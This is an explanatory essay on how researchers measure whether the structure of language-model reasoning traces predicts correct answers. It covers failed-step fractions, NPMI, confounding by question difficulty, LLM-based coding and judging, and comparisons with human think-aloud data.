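# Does the structure of a reasoning trace predict whether the answer is right?

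## Reasoning traces, their structure and the problems they address

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length before giving an answer. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of writing that led to correct answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the approach widely known in 2024 and early 2025. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) note in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* that these models often write tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) before the final answer.

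A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the working a model writes out in ordinary text, including calculations, guesses, checks and changes of mind. Anyone can mark the final answer right or wrong without looking at the trace. Researchers want to know whether the structure of the trace (which steps come first, what each step depends on, how many lead nowhere) differs between attempts that end in right and wrong answers. If it does, a developer could use that structure to flag likely errors or choose among several attempts. Predicting errors this way does not require the trace to be faithful, meaning a true record of the computation inside the model. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) points out that whether traces are faithful remains unclear.

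### One trace, drawn twice

Take a small problem. A rectangular garden has a perimeter of 40 metres and an area of 91 square metres, and edging costs 3 dollars a metre. What does it cost to edge one of the longer sides? A model might write:

1. Half the perimeter is 20, so the two sides add up to 20.
2. The area is 91, so the two sides multiply to 91.
3. Maybe the sides are 1 and 91.
4. Those add up to 92, so that is wrong.
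5. Going back: 91 is also 7 times 13.
6. 7 and 13 add up to 20, so those are the sides.
7. The longer side is 13, and 13 times 3 is 39.

As a chain, the trace is just its steps in the order of writing:

```
1 --> 2 --> 3 --> 4 --> 5 --> 6 --> 7
```

A graph is a set of points, or nodes, joined by lines, or edges. Here an arrow runs from each step to any step that uses it:

```
      3 --> 4   (abandoned)
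     /      ^
    2       1
     \      v
      5 --> 6 --> 7
```

The chain shows the order of the steps but not which earlier steps each one depends on, or which steps go unused. Step 5 comes right after step 4 but depends on step 2 instead. Steps 3 and 4 are a dead end. Step 6 needs both the sum from step 1 and the factors from step 5.

Real traces have no numbering, so researchers have to decide what counts as a step. Feng and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite each trace as a graph and colour the failed attempts differently. "Failed" here means only that the model abandoned the attempt. A trace with no failed attempts can still end in a wrong answer, because a model may follow a mistaken line to the end.

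Li and colleagues build a different kind of graph. Its nodes are stretches of text that show one of 28 elements, which are types of reasoning act or organisation, such as verification or backtracking. Its edges record position in the text: one stretch follows another, lies inside it, or covers nearly the same words. An edge would run from the check in step 4 to the backtracking in step 5, because the backtracking comes right after the check. The "reasoning graph" of a trace can therefore show either which steps depend on which or how stretches of text are positioned, and the two graphs can differ even for the seven-line garden example.

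### Branching and sequence

The garden trace contains two things that people call branching. Steps 3 and 5 form an in-trace branch because they are alternative guesses at the same pair of numbers, and only one has to work. Steps 1 and 2 form a decomposition, which means splitting a problem into parts and later combining the results. Each turns one fact about the garden into a condition on the sides, and the solution needs both. The two structures can look similar on a diagram, since lines fork or meet in both, but a failed part of a decomposition makes the whole solution fail, while a failed alternative only takes some time and clutters the text.

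Parallel sampling produces many separate traces for the same question, and each could be a plain chain with no fork in it. A researcher gives the model the question repeatedly, and the attempts differ because the model's word choice is partly random. A vote or scoring rule then picks an answer. Feng and colleagues drew 16 traces per question for their main comparison and 64 per problem to test selection.

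"Branching" can mean splitting a problem into parts, starting lines of reasoning that are later abandoned, or generating several attempts, and results that seem to conflict often concern different senses of the word. Li and colleagues found that decomposition was among the elements most predictive of a correct answer. Feng and colleagues found that a larger share of steps in abandoned branches was associated with wrong answers, and they raised accuracy by generating 64 attempts and keeping the one with the smallest such share. These findings are compatible because a model can split a problem well, follow few dead ends, and still benefit from several attempts.

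"Sequential" also has two meanings. In Li and colleagues' list of elements, sequential organisation describes text whose steps are in an order that matters, as in a recipe or a proof. Sequential computation is work by the machine in which each stage needs the result of the one before. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so the whole garden trace, including its dead end, is sequential computation even though its graph forks. Sixteen samples can run in parallel, but none can use another's results.

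A claim that sequential reasoning beats parallel reasoning might mean that one long trace beats many short ones of the same total length, or that straight traces beat forking ones. Evidence for the first claim does not support the second.

### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

What counts as good structure may depend on the problem, so researchers classify problems as well as traces. The usual distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems owes much to Simon (1973), *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, which lists six characteristics and counts a problem as well structured to the extent that it has them. First, there is a definite test that a machine could apply to any proposed solution. The next three require that someone can lay out in advance, in a "problem space", the starting point, the goal and every state in between, the moves from one state to the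 next, and whatever the solver could learn about the problem. Fifth, if solving the problem means acting on the world, the solver must represent the consequences accurately. Sixth, all of this must take only a practicable amount of computation.

An ill-structured problem lacks some of these. Simon works through the example of designing a house. The architect starts with no definite test of a good design, and no list of possible forms and materials would be complete. An architect who uses a standard plan has a much better structured problem. There is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of problem, partly because structure depends on the solver. A computation can be practical for one machine and impractical for another. Simon even suggests that there are hardly any well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that someone has formalized for a solver.

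*Toward a design theory of problem solving* (Jonassen, 2000), written for people who design teaching, sorts problems into eleven types. Li and colleagues use an extended version of this typology to sort their questions. Algorithmic problems, such as converting 68 degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius, are at the well-structured end and need only a fixed procedure. Diagnosis-solution problems, which Li and colleagues put in the middle of the range, ask what is wrong and what to do about it. For example, yellow patches on a lawn might come from drought, insects or a fungus, and once the gardener has settled on a cause there may be several reasonable treatments. Dilemmas, such as how far a government should redistribute wealth, are at the ill-structured end. EduTechWiki's *Problem solving* page, which reproduces part of Jonassen's table, describes a dilemma as a vexing decision with no solution and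 irreconcilable perspectives.

Jonassen and Hung (2008), in *All Problems are Not Equal*, attribute a problem's difficulty to both its structuredness and its complexity, which includes how much knowledge the problem requires and how intricate its procedures are. A competition algebra problem can therefore be very well structured and still be very hard.

"Ill-structured" and "not verifiable" also mean different things, though people often treat them as the same. SERC's *Well structured versus Ill structured problems* (2010), a page for teachers, defines a well-structured problem as one that yields a right answer through an appropriate algorithm. For Simon, a mechanical test of the answer is only one of six characteristics of such a problem. He points out that a proof checker can settle whether a proof is valid, but the person looking for the proof may need an analogy or a method from outside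 the original problem space, which nobody could have listed beforehand. Finding a proof can therefore be verifiable and still be partly ill structured. Similarly, the search for a medical diagnosis can be open-ended even when a biopsy later settles it. Conversely, a long routine calculation that nobody has carried out before is well structured, but in practice a researcher has no known answer to check it against.

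The distinction affects what "correct" means in the data. Li and colleagues had one model, GPT-4.1, judge each response against a reference. For verifiable problems the reference was the known answer, and for the others it was a response written by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A structure that predicts whether GPT-4.1 marks a response to a dilemma as correct may therefore partly predict how closely the response resembles Claude's. The models averaged 62.4% on well-structured problems, 51.7% on intermediate ones and 57.5% on ill-structured ones. Because the marks do not measure the same thing for each type, these averages do not establish that dilemmas are easier than diagnoses. Only 539 of the 10,597 text problems are ill-structured.

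### What it means for structure to predict success

When researchers report that dead ends predict failure, they could mean that traces with more dead ends are more often wrong across the whole collection of traces, that this holds among several attempts at the same question, or that dead ends cause wrong answers.

The claim about the whole collection is the easiest to establish and to misread. Suppose a model attempts two questions ten times each. Every attempt at the easy question has one dead end, and nine attempts are right. Every attempt at the hard question has five dead ends, and two attempts are right. In the pooled data, attempts with more dead ends fail much more often, but the difficulty of the question accounts for the entire pattern. Within each question, the number of dead ends can't predict which attempts are right, because every attempt has the same number. Such a correlation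 could still help someone decide which answers to double-check, but it gives no reason to think that a model would do better with fewer dead ends.

Pooling different models has a similar effect, because an element that is common in strong models and rare in weak ones will correlate with correct answers even if it contributes nothing to them. Most of the 16 text models that Li and colleagues studied make meaningful use of at least 25 of the 28 elements, but DeepHermes-3, the least accurate, uses only 8.

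Feng and colleagues controlled for the question by having each model attempt every question 16 times and comparing each trace with the average for its own question. They dropped questions on which all the attempts were right or all were wrong, since these allow no comparison between right and wrong attempts. If a correlation remains, then of two attempts by the same model at the same question, the one with fewer dead ends is more likely to be right, and the question's difficulty cannot explain why.

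A structural feature that predicts wrong answers may still not cause them. A model that misreads the question in its first line might write pages of failed attempts and then answer wrongly, and deleting those attempts would not correct the misreading. Showing causation requires changing the structure and seeing what happens to the answer. Feng and colleagues did this by cutting failed branches out of traces, and Li and colleagues by instructing models to follow an order of steps typical of successful traces. Feng and colleagues also count their selection test, in which they ranked 64 attempts and kept the best, as causal evidence. It doesn't seem to be, because ranking alters no trace and would work just as well if dead ends were only a symptom of another problem.

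The long argument over whether longer traces are better comes partly from the same confusion. In one line of work, researchers append "wait" to make a model continue reasoning, and report higher accuracy. Feng and colleagues compare traces that models wrote without this prompt and find that, for the same question, the shorter ones are more often right. Both results can be true, because a prompt to reconsider might correct some wrong answers even if models, left alone, write the most when they are failing to solve the problem. Results from the interventions also vary. In some studies that Feng and colleagues cite, appending "wait" repeatedly helps at first and then hurts.

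### Which traces researchers can read

All of this work requires the whole trace. Anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs the model can read every token it writes, so at the end of 2026 outside researchers can count on full traces only from open-weight models, such as those in the DeepSeek, Qwen, Olmo and gpt-oss families. The developer of a proprietary model decides how much of the trace to return, and may return only a summary. In September 2025 Feng and colleagues could include two proprietary models with readable traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini, alongside eight open-weight ones. The 16 text models that Li and colleagues studied are all open-weight, and range from DeepSeek-R1 down to models with 1.5 billion parameters.

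Most studies of trace structure therefore use open-weight models from 2025. Stronger models might abandon fewer attempts or abandon them for different reasons. Outsiders cannot check this directly when a developer withholds the full trace.

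## How the link between structure and success is measured

Researchers represent the structural elements of each trace as numbers and test whether those numbers correlate with correct answers. Their choices of method can strengthen or weaken the link they report, and a careless comparison can produce a link where none exists.

### Coding a trace

Li and colleagues drew their 28 elements from research on human thinking and sorted them into four groups:

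| Group | What it covers | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning invariants | Properties of any valid reasoning | Logical coherence, compositionality, productivity, conceptual processing |
| Meta-cognitive controls | Choosing and monitoring an approach | Self-awareness, context awareness, strategy selection, goal management, evaluation |
| Reasoning representations | Ways of organising knowledge and steps | Sequential, hierarchical, network, ordinal, causal, temporal and spatial organisation |
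| Reasoning operations | Actions that build, check or change the reasoning | Context alignment, knowledge alignment, verification, selective attention, adaptive detail management, decomposition and integration, representational restructuring, pattern recognition, abstraction, forward chaining, backward chaining, backtracking |

Compositionality means building a complex idea out of simpler ones, and productivity means generating new ideas from a limited stock of parts. Verification checks a particular step or conclusion, whereas evaluation judges how the whole attempt is going, though a line such as "this is getting messy, something must be off" could be either. Backtracking happens at a particular place in the text, but some elements are harder to locate. Logical coherence, for example, is a property of a whole argument, so it is not obvious which sentences a coder should mark for it.

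GPT-4.1 codes the traces. For each element, it receives a definition, typical signs in the text, a scoring rubric and worked examples. It returns the start and end positions of every stretch of text, or span, that shows the element. It also scores the trace 0 if the element is absent, 1 if it is partially present and 2 if it is present. In the garden problem, "Those add up to 92, so that is wrong" would be a span of verification. The 16 text models produced 169,552 traces, which require about 4.7 million scores, far too many for people to assign.

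Longer traces contain more elements simply because there is more text. On the 30 problems that both people and models solved, the rank correlation between a trace's length and its total score was 0.64 for people and 0.76 for models. Li and colleagues therefore adjust each score:

```
adjusted score = score x ln(368) / ln(number of words in the trace)
```

A trace of 368 words, the median on those problems, keeps its score. A score of 2 falls to about 1.55 in a trace of 2,000 words and rises to about 2.57 in one of 100 words. They use the logarithm of length because a score cannot go above 2 before adjustment, so extra words add less to it as a trace gets longer. They apply the adjustment when comparing how much of an element different traces contain, but they do not list the association scores described next among its uses, so length may still affect those scores.

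### PMI, PPMI and NPMI

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. Church and Hanks (1990) used it in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* to find pairs of words that appear near each other unusually often. Here the pair is an element of the trace and a correct answer. Positive PMI (PPMI) replaces negative values with zero. Normalised PMI (NPMI), which Bouma (2009) proposed in *Normalized (Pointwise) Mutual Information in Collocation Extraction*, rescales PMI to range from -1 to 1.

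```
PMI  = ln [ p(element and correct) / ( p(element) x p(correct) ) ]
PPMI = PMI if PMI is above 0, otherwise 0
NPMI = PMI / -ln p(element and correct)
```

Suppose 600 of 1,000 traces are correct, and an element occurs in 400, of which 300 are correct. If the element were unrelated to success, we would expect 60% of those 400, or 240, to be correct. The ratio of 300 to 240 is 1.25, so PMI is ln 1.25, or about 0.22. Dividing by -ln 0.3, which is about 1.20, gives an NPMI of about 0.19. An NPMI of this size can reflect quite a large difference in success rates. Here, 75% of the traces with the element are correct, compared with 50% of those without it.

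The division matters most for rare elements. An element that occurs in only five traces and one that occurs in 300 both have a PMI of 0.51 if all their traces are correct, but their NPMIs are 0.10 and 0.42. Ranking by NPMI therefore favours elements that are common as well as predictive.

An element can also be too common to score well. Suppose one occurs in 990 of the 1,000 traces, and all ten traces without it are wrong. This is the strongest evidence possible in these data that the element is necessary. Yet its NPMI is only 0.02, because 600 of the 990 traces are correct and 594 would be expected by chance. No element that occurs in 990 of these traces can score higher, however important it is. In Li and colleagues' coding of case analysis problems, logical coherence was present in 99% of model traces and had an NPMI of 0.04. It could have received that score whether it was useless or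 indispensable.

An element's PMI with success is highest when every trace with the element is correct. The ratio inside the logarithm is then 1 / p(correct), so PMI cannot exceed -ln p(correct), which is 0.51 when 60% of traces are correct and 0.11 when 90% are. The same element can therefore get a lower PMI on easy problems just because the maximum is lower.

The ceiling on PPMI varies with accuracy, which complicates comparisons between types of problem. Based on average PPMI, Li and colleagues report that elements are more strongly associated with success on less structured problems. The averages are 0.09 on well-structured problems, 0.30 on intermediate ones and 0.22 on ill-structured ones. At the models' average accuracies, the corresponding ceilings are roughly 0.47, 0.66 and 0.55. The averages differ proportionally much more than the ceilings do, so the ceiling accounts for only a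 small part of the pattern.

Chance also tends to inflate PPMI when elements are rare. The text corpus has 84 diagnosis-solution problems, which gives 1,344 traces across 16 models. An element in 1% of them occurs about 13 times, and about six of those traces should be correct by chance. If eight happen to be correct, PPMI is about 0.30. If only four are, PMI is about -0.40, but PPMI is zero. Chance variation can therefore raise the average over the elements but not lower it, so small sets of problems will tend to have a higher average PPMI even if no element is related to correctness.

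### From spans to a typical and a successful topology

Li and colleagues also use NPMI in summarising the order of elements. They first connect the spans of each trace with three kinds of edge.

- If the later span runs from 110 to 205, the starts differ by 10 characters and the ends by 5. The total is below the threshold of 20, so the edge is PARALLEL: the two elements occupy nearly the same words.
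- If it runs from 150 to 210, the first span covers 50 of its 60 characters. That is more than the threshold of 80%, so the edge is CONTAINS.
- If it runs from 220 to 300, the edge is NEXT.

Each span keeps only its first NEXT edge, so that edge links it to the element right after it and not to every later one. The twenty-character cutoff is only three or four words long, so a small error in where GPT-4.1 places a span can change the kind of edge.

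Li and colleagues then combine the traces for each type of problem, using only elements with a score of 2, and build two seven-element graphs. The typical topology starts with the element that most often comes first and grows by adding the most frequent transitions. The successful topology starts with the opening element most associated with correct answers and grows by adding the transitions with the highest NPMI. Both procedures are greedy, meaning they take the best option at each step without checking whether a different earlier choice would have given a better graph overall.

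A graph built this way need not match any actual trace. If half the traces go from selective attention to forward chaining and stop there, and the other half go from forward chaining to verification, a greedy procedure could join all three elements into a sequence that appears in none of the traces. The typical topology can also start with an element that most traces don't start with. On diagnosis-solution problems, it starts with forward chaining because that element comes first in 45% of the traces, more often than any other.

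The typical topology also includes correct traces, so comparing the two graphs contrasts what models usually do with what is associated with success. This comparison may understate the difference between right and wrong attempts or show it in the wrong place.

### Confounding by difficulty

The formulas above pool all the traces, so differences in question difficulty can greatly distort their results. For example, a dataset might have 500 traces on easy questions, of which 90% are correct and 10% branch, and 500 on hard questions, of which 30% are correct and 70% branch. Within each group, branching makes no difference to the chance of being right.

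| | Traces | Branching | Correct | Branching and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 50 | 450 | 45 |
| Hard | 500 | 350 | 150 | 105 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 150 |

On the easy questions, 45 of the 50 branching traces are correct, the same 90% as for the other traces. On the hard questions, 105 of the 350 branching traces are correct, the same 30% as for the others. NPMI is therefore exactly zero in both groups. In the pooled data, 240 correct branching traces would be expected by chance, but there are only 150, so PMI is ln 0.625, or -0.47, and NPMI is about -0.25. This association is stronger than the 0.19 in the earlier example, even though branching has no effect on correctness.

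Li and colleagues compute NPMI separately for each type of problem, which controls for differences in difficulty between types but not within them. Algorithmic problems, for example, range from unit conversion to competition mathematics, so differences in difficulty alone could account for backtracking's NPMI of -0.173 on these problems.

They also pool the 16 models, and the gap between strong and weak models varies widely with the type of problem. Model accuracy ranges from 48.4% to 87.2% on story problems and from 4.8% to 86.9% on diagnosis-solution problems. An element that strong models use more will therefore look much more predictive on diagnosis-solution problems than on story problems, even if it has no effect on accuracy in either. This seems a more serious objection than the ceiling on PMI to the claim that elements matter more on less structured problems.

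### Comparing attempts at the same question

The same example illustrates how Feng and colleagues compare each trace with the average for its question. Suppose the 500 easy traces are all attempts at one question and the 500 hard ones are attempts at another. On the easy question, 10% of attempts branch and 90% are right. The researcher subtracts these averages, so an attempt scores 1 - 0.1 = 0.9 for branching if it branches and -0.1 if it doesn't, and 1 - 0.9 = 0.1 for correctness if it is right and -0.9 if it is wrong. The researcher does the same for the hard question with its own averages, then correlates the branching scores with the correctness scores over all 1,000 traces. The correlation between branching and correctness is -0.375 before the subtraction and zero after it.

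Their second method is a mixed-effects model, a regression in which each question has its own starting level:

```
ln [ p / (1 - p) ] = b0 + b1 x metric + u(question)
```

Here p is the probability that a trace is correct, the metric is a property of the trace such as its length, and u is lower for harder questions. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. If b1 were -2 for the share of steps in failed attempts, raising that share from 0.1 to 0.3 would lower the log-odds by 0.4, reducing a 50% chance of success to about 40%.

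Subtraction is safer because it does not need the model's assumption that u is a random draw unrelated to the metric. That assumption is false in the example above, because language models branch more on the harder question. The resulting error becomes small with many attempts per question. In Feng and colleagues' data the two methods agree, since b1 was significant and had the same sign wherever the correlation was significant.

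Neither method removes differences between attempts at the same question. One such difference is temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. For most models, Feng and colleagues spread the 16 attempts over four temperatures, from 0.3 to 1.0. A higher temperature might produce both more dead ends and more mistakes. But they ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet only at 1.0, and its wrong answers still had a larger share of failed steps, so temperature is unlikely to explain the whole association.

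Li and colleagues could not make the same comparison with their corpus, because each model attempted each question only once. They could instead subtract the question and model averages, which would remove much of the confounding. They use a mixed-effects model with terms for both, but only to measure how the amount of each element differs between story problems and case analyses.

### Drawing graphs of dependence

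Graphs that show which steps depend on which others need a different method from the span graphs, and the published methods differ in what counts as a step.

Feng and colleagues have Claude 3.7 Sonnet write each graph as code for Graphviz, a program that draws graphs from text descriptions. They prompt it to make one node per distinct step and to colour failed attempts pink. The failed-step fraction (FSF) is the number of pink nodes divided by the total number of nodes. The garden trace would have nine nodes, including one for the problem statement and one for the final answer. Two would be pink, so its FSF would be 2/9, or 22%. The measure depends quite heavily on how finely the labeller divides the text. If Claude had treated the wrong guess and its check as a single step, the FSF would be 1/8, or 12.5%.

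In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) divide the work into smaller questions. Their method, CoT2Graph, first cuts the trace wherever a phrase such as "Wait" or "Therefore" signals a new step, and merges pieces shorter than 100 characters with their neighbours. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then labels the relation between each pair of steps as inference, background knowledge, observation, reflection on the reasoning, repetition or none, and rates its strength from 0 to 10. Finally, the method merges steps that repeat each other. Each judgement is simple, but there are many of them. A trace of 62 steps, about the average for one of their models, has 1,891 pairs.

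A third method uses a reasoning model's hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it processes each sentence, so it needs no model to read the text. According to Feng and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) group similar states into clusters, treat each cluster as a node, and connect the nodes in the order they appear in the trace. The edges therefore show order rather than dependence, and a trace that returns to an earlier cluster forms a loop. A person cannot check a node by reading it, because it is a region of the network's activity rather than a statement. Banfi and colleagues tried a related method, using sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) to cut traces into steps. The results were unstable, and in pilot runs the groupings often followed sentence length and stock phrases more than the content of the reasoning. Hidden states may do better, but it seems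 worth checking whether their clusters have the same problem.

### How far the labels agree with people

Feng and colleagues report 90% agreement with human labels, but for a measure other than the graphs. For this measure, another model, Llama 4 Maverick, labels each chunk of a trace as progress or review, where review means checking, restating or undoing earlier work. Feng and colleagues labelled 30 traces themselves, each with about 40 chunks, and compared their labels with the model's. The labels match on 88.6% of the text. The model misses about 16% of the text that people label as review and wrongly marks as review about 3% of the text that people label as progress, so it underestimates the amount of review.

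The paper reports no comparison with human annotations for the graphs or the failed-step labels, which FSF depends on. The code for all of Claude's graphs ran without errors, but this shows only that the code was valid. It would be useful to know how often two people would mark the same attempts in a trace as abandoned.

Banfi and colleagues did check their edges, and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

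```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

In the study with six labels, chance alone would give about 19% agreement, so the observed 85.3% makes a kappa of about 0.82. Feng and colleagues used two labels, for which chance would give about 51%, so their 88.6% makes a kappa of about 0.77. Agreement was therefore slightly better in the six-label study after correcting for chance, despite the lower percentage.

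The 0.82 comes from a small sample of 95 edges from three traces. It measures how well the small model agrees with the majority vote of three annotators (one of the researchers, an outside participant and a Claude model). The small model's kappa is 0.83 with one of the two people and 0.77 with the other. The two people's kappa with each other is 0.81, so the model agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other.

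The accuracy of a whole graph is less clear. Banfi and colleagues chose the 95 edges so that most labels appeared about equally often, but in a long trace most pairs of steps may well be unrelated. The annotators found a relation in three of the 19 pairs that the model labelled "none". At that error rate, a trace with 1,500 of its 1,891 pairs labelled "none" would be missing more than 200 edges. The sample also contains only one pair that the model labelled as repetition, the label used to decide which steps to merge.

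Li and colleagues report no agreement figure for the coding of their traces. Two people scored a pilot set of human traces for all 28 elements, and the team kept the lower score where the two scores differed. The team used these scores to refine GPT-4.1's instructions over several rounds, and the same two people reviewed its output each time. This process probably improved the coding, but it does not measure how good the final coding was on the model traces. The paper does report an agreement figure, an intraclass correlation of 0.593, but it comes from a separate exercise in which people and GPT-4.1 coded research papers.

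Random coding mistakes usually weaken the measured association, so the true links could be stronger than the published ones. Mistakes that depend on whether the answer is right are more worrying. Feng and colleagues do not give Claude an answer key when it draws a graph, but they note that it can sometimes detect a wrong final answer. If Claude then colours more steps pink, FSF will predict wrong answers partly because Claude detected them. Claude is not prompted to judge correctness, which should limit this effect but does not rule it out.

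### Judging answers without a key

Marking mistakes can at least be detected on problems with a known answer. For dilemmas, Li and colleagues have only Claude Sonnet 4.5's response as a reference. GPT-4.1 rates the response under test as better, equivalent or worse, and both better and equivalent count as correct. For the 30 problems that people also solved, GPT-4.1 rated each answer five times and the majority rating was used.

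The success rate therefore depends on which model wrote the reference, and so does the maximum possible PMI. If 80% of responses match or beat the reference, PMI cannot exceed 0.22. If a better reference lowers that share to 20%, PMI can reach 1.61, even though the traces and their elements are the same.

GPT-4.1 also codes the elements, which is harder to correct for. If it is biased towards a certain kind of writing, such as orderly text that names each consideration in turn, it may find more elements in such traces and also favour the answers that follow them. Length could have a similar effect. Dubois and colleagues (2024) developed *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* because language models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers, and a model that writes long answers may also write long traces with more elements in them. Either bias would make elements look predictive on the problems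 where nobody can check the answer. Using a different model as the judge would help with biases peculiar to GPT-4.1, but not with those that language models share. Addressing shared biases would require comparing a sample of the verdicts with people's.

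## Human and model reasoning on the same thirty problems

If the same elements accompany correct answers in both model traces and human reasoning, they are less likely to be a quirk of model training. Li and colleagues wrote 30 new problems to compare the two: ten story problems, ten diagnosis-solution problems and ten case analyses, which describe a situation with several interested parties and ask for a judgement. None requires specialist knowledge. In one diagnosis-solution problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts but is engaged in person and active on social media. The solver has to work out what is going on and what to do about it.

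The team recruited 240 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Each person solved between 1 and 13 problems while thinking aloud, and software transcribed the recordings. The team dropped 19 transcripts that were nearly empty or not in English, which left 1,346 traces from 236 people, or about 45 per problem. Fifteen models (all the text models except DeepSeek-R1) attempted each problem once, giving 450 traces.

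GPT-4.1 marked 507 of the human answers (38%) correct and 836 incorrect, and gave no clear verdict on three. The published averages imply that about 80% of the model answers were correct, so there are only about 90 incorrect model traces. This gap is a poor measure of who reasons better, because on problems without a known answer, people's unprepared spoken answers had to match a written response from Claude.

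### What people say when they think aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people who think aloud report whatever they are attending to. On their account, speaking changes the thinking very little unless the researcher also asks people to explain themselves or to report things they would not normally notice. The reports are still incomplete, because people don't mention the parts of a step they have practised until it is automatic, and they tend to fall silent under a heavy mental load. If an element is missing from a human trace, that is therefore weak evidence that the person didn't use it.

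After adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements are more common in model traces, but people may have used some of them silently. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it makes the exceptions more notable. Human traces contain 22% more context awareness and 8% more self-awareness. In the texting problem, one participant explained that slow replies hurt because texting was how they stayed connected. Olmo-3-7B gave the same diagnosis, a mismatch in communication styles, but wrote as an outside observer.

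Thinking aloud can also change how well people do. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had 24 students work on four kinds of task, some silently and some aloud. Speaking raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between gambles and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. It didn't significantly change accuracy on anagrams or visual puzzles. Ericsson and Simon's theory had predicted no effect for gambles, so Russo and colleagues recommend checking each task against a silent control group. Li and colleagues don't describe such a group, and speaking may have made the arithmetic in their story problems harder.

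Think-aloud studies used to be small because researchers had to transcribe and code the recordings by hand. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated both steps and recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24. Players combine four numbers to make 24, and anyone can check their answers. Researchers can also avoid the limits of speech by comparing behaviour. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) describes people and models with the same few parameters, such as memory and choice bias, and reports that extended reasoning makes models' inference strategies more human-like.

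### What correct traces have in common

The left half of this table gives the difference in each element's average adjusted score between correct and incorrect traces. The right half gives the change from story problems to case analyses.

| Element | Correct minus incorrect: people | Correct minus incorrect: models | Case analysis minus story: people | Case analysis minus story: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
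| Forward chaining | +0.86 | +0.54 | -0.72 | -0.64 |
| Compositionality | +0.63 | +0.50 | -0.26 | -0.32 |
| Selective attention | +0.51 | +0.59 | +0.05 | -0.20 |
| Decomposition and integration | +0.45 | +0.49 | -0.08 | -0.34 |
| Logical coherence | +0.79 | +0.17 | -0.37 | -0.23 |
| Verification | +0.24 | +0.58 | -0.16 | -0.76 |
| Evaluation | +0.13 | +0.60 | -0.08 | -0.72 |
| Goal management | +0.28 | +0.26 | +0.08 | -0.38 |
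| Self-awareness | -0.06 | +0.33 | +0.12 | -0.16 |
| Backtracking | -0.03 | +0.22 | -0.01 | -0.17 |
| Network organisation | -0.13 | -0.18 | +0.66 | +0.78 |

Twelve elements are significantly more common in the correct traces of both people and models, led by the first four in the table. Network organisation, which links ideas through several kinds of relationship, is significantly less common in the correct traces of both. Li and colleagues suggest that these elements reflect what the problems require of any reasoner.

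The mix of problem types is another possible explanation. Elements that are more common in correct traces also tend to be more common on story problems. Across all 28 elements, the correlation between the two sets of differences is about -0.84 for people and -0.85 for models. If people and models both do better on story problems, forward chaining would appear to predict success for both even if it made no difference within any type of problem.

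The mix of problems can't be the whole explanation. People use only slightly more selective attention on case analyses than on story problems, but their correct traces contain far more of it than their incorrect ones. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem would settle how much the mix contributes. Li and colleagues have enough data to do this, with about 45 human attempts at a typical problem, but they don't report the comparison.

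### Failure is easier to see in people

Logical coherence averages 1.81 in correct human traces and 1.02 in incorrect ones. In model traces, it averages 1.94 when the answer is correct and about 1.76 when it is incorrect, so incorrect model traces are nearly as coherent as correct human ones. The mix of problem types is unlikely to explain the human gap of 0.79, since people's coherence differs by only 0.37 between story problems and case analyses.

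Li and colleagues suggest that language models produce locally consistent text by default, which hides the failure from anyone reading the trace. That seems plausible, but people can also get stuck and stop talking, leaving fragments that a coder is unlikely to call coherent, while models usually keep writing. Some of the difference in coherence may therefore come from people giving up. Repeating the comparison with only the people who reached a definite answer would help test this.

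Meta-cognitive controls also make up more of the content in incorrect human traces, 25% against 17% in correct ones. Most of the increase is in self-awareness, such as remarks about being bad at this type of problem. But the average self-awareness score is only slightly higher in incorrect traces, 0.88 against 0.82. Its share rises largely because incorrect traces contain less of most other elements.

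In model traces, a lack of verification is a better sign of failure than incoherence is. Verification averages 0.79 in correct traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones.

### Why backtracking changes sign

Correct model traces on the thirty problems contain more backtracking and more self-awareness than incorrect ones. On algorithmic problems in Li and colleagues' large corpus of 10,597 text problems, both are associated with wrong answers (NPMIs of -0.173 and -0.072, respectively). Pooling the three problem types or the models could explain why the thirty problems show the opposite pattern.

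Models backtrack less on case analyses than on story problems, so if they also fail more on case analyses, their incorrect traces will contain less backtracking than their correct ones. Li and colleagues don't report accuracy by type for the thirty problems. As a rough guide, the same 15 models average 71.5% on story problems, 43.1% on diagnosis-solution problems and 53.2% on case analyses in the large corpus. If the 90 or so errors on the thirty problems follow the same proportions, about 19 are on story problems, 39 on diagnosis-solution problems and 32 on case analyses. Story problems would then make up 36% of the correct traces and 22% of the incorrect ones.

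```
expected difference = (0.36 - 0.22) x 0.17 = about 0.02
observed difference = 0.22
```

This assumes that models backtrack as little on diagnosis-solution problems as on case analyses, because the published figures don't report diagnosis-solution problems separately. If so, pooling the problem types explains about a tenth of the difference in backtracking and even less of the difference in self-awareness. Pooling could explain the whole difference in backtracking only in an extreme case, such as if nearly every error were on one type of problem where models hardly ever backtrack.

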